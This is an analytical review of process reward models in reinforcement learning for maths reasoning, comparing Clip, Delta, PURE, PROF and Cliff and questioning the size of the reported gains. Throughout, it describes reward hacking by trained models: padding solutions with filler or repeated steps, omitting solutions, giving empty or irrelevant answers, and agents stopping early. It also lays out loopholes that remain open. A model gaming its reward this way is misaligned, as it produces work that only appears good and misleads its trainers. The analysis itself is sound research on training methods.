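Both the raw PRM scores and the length penalty gave much higher returns to solutions padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step. When the final sentence was repeated often enough, both the length penalty and length normalisation gave the padded solution a higher return.

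Length normalisation fails because it makes the return the average score, so padding helps whenever it scores above that average. The five headings average 0.956. Adding ten nonsense steps at 0.13 would lower the average to about 0.41, but adding ten copies of a sentence scoring 0.99 would raise it to about 0.98. A PRM should score a correct final answer highly, so repeating that answer could raise the return in this way.

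The form of the length penalty is less clear. The text describes it as constant for each step, but the formula subtracts $k\,c$ from step $k$, so the penalty grows with each step. If the penalty is constant, the model can keep increasing its total reward by adding filler steps that score above $c$, whereas a growing penalty eventually outweighs the reward for each added step. The results fit a constant penalty better, unless $c$ was very small.

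Clip and Delta both limited the returns for nonsense steps and repeated middle steps. With Clip, the return fell further as the padding grew. The result for Delta follows from its formula, because the total depends only on the first step, which the padding left unchanged. The test compares whole solutions, while training credits each step separately, so it could not have detected any remaining incentive to add steps.

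### What the model can still exploit

Delta alone leaves an incentive to add padding steps, because each step before the last earns credit for its score and the last step earns none. If a padding step scores 0.20 and doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, the update favours writing it over finishing immediately by 0.20. With a KL weight of 0.1, this could multiply the odds of writing the padding by up to $e^2$, or about 7.4. The increase matters little if the starting model would almost never write that step, but it could matter once a solution has begun to repeat itself. Delta did keep training stable, and the incentive is still far weaker than with raw scores, where each padding step also earns credit for all the padding after it.

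*Cliff* (2026), which describes a method based on the first mistake in a solution, gives two conditions that together rule out gains from length. A correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than an incorrect one, and an incorrect solution must not be able to raise its total advantage by extending the part before its first mistake. The second condition concerns the credit summed over the solution, which is different from the total reward. Before PPO subtracts the value model's predictions, Delta alone does not meet the second condition, because each extra step adds a positive score. PR-Clip-Delta meets it, because no step's process credit can be above zero.

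However, *Cliff* does not treat the second condition as essential. Extending the sound part of a solution is desirable if the new text is real reasoning but harmful if it is padding, and only the judge's verdict distinguishes the two. Clip and Delta likewise depend on the PRM to make this distinction. The PRM scored "Establish formula" at 0.96, so Clip with a threshold of 0.9 does not penalize it. The model no longer gains by writing such headings, but it has no incentive to remove them. Under Delta alone, the heading still earns more credit than a useful step that the PRM scores at 0.7.

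The last step carries no penalty, which could create another loophole. Under PR-Clip-Delta, every earlier step can only lose reward, so the model could avoid all penalties by putting its doubtful reasoning into the last step or by writing the whole solution as one step. The success reward would still favour correct answers, but the PRM would no longer have any influence. A falling step count is therefore a warning sign with this method.

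Another option is to limit how long the process reward applies. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on AI agents trained to edit video. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agents reasoned longer and reflected more often than with the fixed weight. The same schedule would work with PR-Clip-Delta, and the model could then exploit any remaining loopholes in the step scores only early in training.

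## Judging whether the process reward earns its place

Clip and Delta kept training stable, but a stable run with a PRM can still produce a model no better than one trained on the success reward alone. Gao and colleagues first compared the two approaches on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the model that had collapsed under the raw step scores. The table gives the final model's accuracy on the MATH test set after five epochs.

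| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success reward + PR-Clip-Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

In greedy accuracy on the 5,000 test problems, Delta solved five more than the success reward alone, Clip solved 14 fewer, and PR-Clip-Delta solved 43 more. In sampling accuracy, all three versions beat the success reward alone, by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

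### Gains over the untrained model and over the success reward

The researchers then trained five more models with PR-Clip-Delta. Their main results compare each trained model with its untrained version, so the gains include the whole effect of reinforcement learning, not just that of the process reward. The appendix also gives results for training with the success reward alone. The first three columns below show greedy accuracy on MATH, and the last two show how many points PR-Clip-Delta added over the success reward alone.

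| Model (all Instruct versions) | Untrained (%) | Success reward (%) | With PR-Clip-Delta (%) | Added, greedy | Added, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | −0.42 | +0.97 |
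| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | +0.22 | +1.27 |

On average, training with PR-Clip-Delta raised greedy accuracy by 2.0 points over the untrained models, while training with the success reward alone raised it by 1.6. The process reward added about 0.4 points to greedy accuracy and 1.2 to sampling accuracy. On GSM8K, it added about 0.4 points to sampling accuracy.

Little of the paper's most impressive gain comes from the PRM. Sampling accuracy on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose by 28.46 points, from 52.76% to 81.22%, but training on the success reward alone raised it to 79.95%, so the process reward added only 1.27 points. According to a footnote, before RL training the model tended to produce strange characters when sampling at temperature 1, which ruined solutions it could otherwise complete. Its greedy accuracy was already 83.30% and rose by only 0.08 points, or four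 problems, which suggests that the model mostly learned to avoid bad tokens rather than to do harder maths.

### How much could be chance

A score of $p$ on $n$ problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 5,000 problems, that is about 0.6 points for most of these models, and about 0.9 points for the difference between two independent scores. By this estimate, none of the gains under greedy decoding is clearly larger than sampling noise.

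This is a little too harsh, because both models answer the same problems and only the problems that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If those make up a share $d$ of the $n$ problems, the standard error of a small difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.45 points when $d$ is 10% and 0.63 when it is 20%. The largest greedy gain, 0.86 points, would then be 1.9 or 1.4 standard errors from zero. The paper does not report $d$.

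The paper also does not report repeated runs. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds will end with somewhat different scores, and the calculation above does not account for this variation.

Pooling the six models is more informative than looking at any one of them. If their differences are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average gain in greedy accuracy is about −0.1 to 0.8 points. For sampling accuracy, which improved in all six models, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 points. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the models belong to one family and the same completer labelled the data for every PRM. The sampling gain still looks real, but the greedy gain could be zero.

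The average greedy gain may also be slightly too high. PR-Clip-Delta had the best greedy score of the three versions on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and the best of three noisy scores tends to overstate the true performance. Without that model, the average gain falls to under 0.3 points.

Repeating the comparison would probably take many runs because the gain in greedy accuracy is so small. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point, detecting a true gain of 0.4 points four times out of five would take about 25 runs with the process reward and 25 without it. A gain of 1.2 points would need only three or four of each. One run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 32 Nvidia H100 processors about eight hours, so the 50 runs needed to detect the smaller gain would take nearly 13,000 processor-hours.

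### What the gain is worth

Gao and colleagues also measured Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled solutions is correct, which they treat as a rough upper bound on what a model can do. The process reward raised Pass@16 by only 0.1 points on average. It therefore seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, without helping them solve many new ones.

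Gao et al. claim in the main text that adding PR-Clip-Delta improved every model on every measure except the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, but the appendix contains further exceptions. On MATH, Pass@16 fell from 83.40% to 83.22% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and stayed at 61.70% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Qwen2-7B-Instruct also lost 0.08 percentage points of greedy accuracy on GSM8K, or one problem. These exceptions are tiny, and several of the gains are no bigger.

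For all six models, greedy decoding after training on the success reward alone beat sampling after training with PR-Clip-Delta, usually by about two points. Someone who needs only one answer per problem can therefore get a gain of this size by lowering the temperature, without a process reward. The process reward's gain under sampling matters more to someone who needs varied solutions, for example to take a majority vote.

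Increasing the batch size is another option. With the success reward alone, going from 1,024 to 4,096 problems per batch raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 59.06% to 60.14%. This gain is more than twice what the process reward added to the same model's greedy accuracy. But the larger batch barely changed sampling accuracy, which the process reward raised by 1.78 points.

The PRM needs labeled training data, and it has to score every step the model writes during reinforcement learning. The paper does not compare the two rewards using equal compute, so it is unclear whether longer or larger success-reward runs using the same resources would have done as well.

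All six models come from the Qwen family, none has more than 7 billion parameters, and both benchmarks contain maths problems with short final answers. GSM8K already left little room for improvement in 2024, as the best of these models scored 95.6% before any further training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the limit on model size and expect stronger reward models to bring larger benefits. They may be right, because the labels came from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which solves 57.5% of MATH problems, while the PRMs trained on those labels had to judge models that solve more than 75%. A weak completer can fail to reach the right answer from correct steps and so label them as wrong.

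### What other developers chose

A limited literature search found no independent test of Clip or Delta, and later papers on process rewards used other baselines. *PRPO* (2026), for example, compares its method with GRPO, averaged PRM scores and a method called PURE.

The best-known training run of the following months used no PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for a correct answer and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

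DeepSeek's result is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal without a process reward. It is weaker evidence against a bounded process reward, because DeepSeek's paper reports no run with anything like Clip or Delta. DeepSeek's run was also much longer, at 10,400 updates, and its KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, where Gao and colleagues used 0.1. A longer run and a weaker penalty both give a model more opportunity to find any loopholes in the reward.

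Gao and five of his eight co-authors on the Clip and Delta paper also did without a process reward in their next large project. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for faster reinforcement learning, tested on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The team rewarded only the final answer, using a rule-based check, and described this as common practice. The paper is about training speed, and a standard reward makes it easier to compare systems, so this choice is not a retraction of the earlier work. But they evidently did not consider PR-Clip-Delta necessary for good results.

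### PURE and the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the exploitation of PRMs on adding step scores together. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the lowest score, and later steps have a return of zero. The return stays bounded however long the solution gets, as it does under Delta.

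PURE is closer to Clip than it looks. If a solution has one bad step, applying PURE's minimum rule to clipped scores gives the same returns as Clip. If it has several, Clip adds up the penalties, while the minimum rule counts only the largest, so a long attempt at a hard problem can't accumulate penalties under PURE.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on human labels. When they summed its scores, training collapsed by update 25. The model had learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, and to leave out the solution. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

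The minimum rule delayed exploitation but did not prevent it, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. With PRM scores as the only reward, the model reached an average of 49.3%, then began to exploit the PRM at update 270 by giving empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it can give a high score to a harmless remark that is the whole answer.

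Adding true answers for 10% of the problems prevented this failure. The resulting model averaged 53.3%, while a model trained only on answer checks, with true answers for all 8,000 problems, averaged 48.3%. Taken at face value, this five-point gain is far larger than any in the Clip and Delta experiments.

Most of the five-point average gain comes from one small test, however. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American school competition, the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems. That accounts for 4.5 of the five points, and the average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. The other two models trained give better evidence. The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 43.8% to 47.6%, with gains on four of the five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it rose from 40.6% to 43.3%, with no difference on AMC23.

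Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint saved during each run, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. In their published training records, *Logs of PURE*, the average was 48.3% with true answers for 80 of the 8,000 problems, 53.3% with 800, and 50.9% with all 8,000. It is hard to see why ten times as many correct answers should make a model worse, so differences of two or three points in this average may well be due to chance.

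The logs also complicate the case against summing, because training with summed scores stayed stable and reached 51.2% when every problem had a true answer. Gao and colleagues also had true answers for every problem, but their model collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that the PRM in the PURE experiments could give bad steps negative scores and theirs could not, so padding a solution with extra steps did not automatically raise the reward in PURE.

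PURE's most useful finding may be that it performed well with a tenth of the true answers, though this isn't its headline result. This would matter where answers are expensive to obtain. Gao and colleagues studied a setting with an answer for every problem, so the advantage disappears there.

### Filtering solutions instead of rewarding steps

A PRM can also influence training without contributing to the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) base the reward only on the final answer, but they sample more solutions than they need and use the PRM to decide which to train on. Their method, PROF, keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores. It selects incorrect solutions either at random or by low step scores, and it keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions as even as possible.

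The researchers compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with a blended reward that added the average PRM score to the answer check. Each figure is an average over five benchmarks, with 16 sampled solutions per problem.

| Starting model | GRPO (%) | Blended reward (%) | PROF, random incorrect (%) | PROF, ranked incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
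| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did worse than no PRM in all three cases. Solutions kept growing longer as the model wrote wordy, repetitive steps that raised its average score. PROF used the same PRM and did better than GRPO, except when it ranked the incorrect solutions of the LLaMA model. This is fairly strong evidence that how a PRM is used in training matters more than whether one is used.

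PROF still pushes the policy somewhat towards steps that the PRM scores highly, since the filter is more likely to keep a correct solution padded with them. But padding can't make a wrong answer count as correct, and the ranking penalises solutions with only one step or with too many.

The filter is also less accurate than its results might suggest. Ye and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to check the reasoning in correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26% of them. Discarding the lower-ranked half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, 6% of PROF's correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO. PROF needs more compute than GRPO because of its extra sampling and scoring, although Ye and colleagues report that it kept a lead of almost two points on the 7-billion-parameter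 model when both methods used the same amount of compute.

### Cliff and the first mistake

*Cliff* replaces the PRM with a general-purpose language model that acts as a teacher. The teacher tries to solve the problem, and if its answer is correct, it reads the failed attempts of the model being trained and marks the first mistake in each. The text from the mistake onwards gets the usual negative feedback, while the text before it gets a higher advantage. If the teacher can't solve the problem, training falls back to GRPO.

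On four maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 61.7% with GRPO and 65.7% with Cliff and the strongest teacher. In a control where the same teacher judged only whether the whole solution was correct, the model averaged 62.4%, so most of the gain came from locating the mistake. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, trained on programming tasks with the strongest teacher, scored 24.9% with both Cliff and the control.

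Padding is also a risk here. The standard setting gives the text before the first mistake no extra positive credit. When that text instead received as much credit as a correct solution, the average solution became 30% longer and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. The experiments did not include any PRM, so they can't show whether a teacher that finds one mistake is better than a PRM that scores every step.
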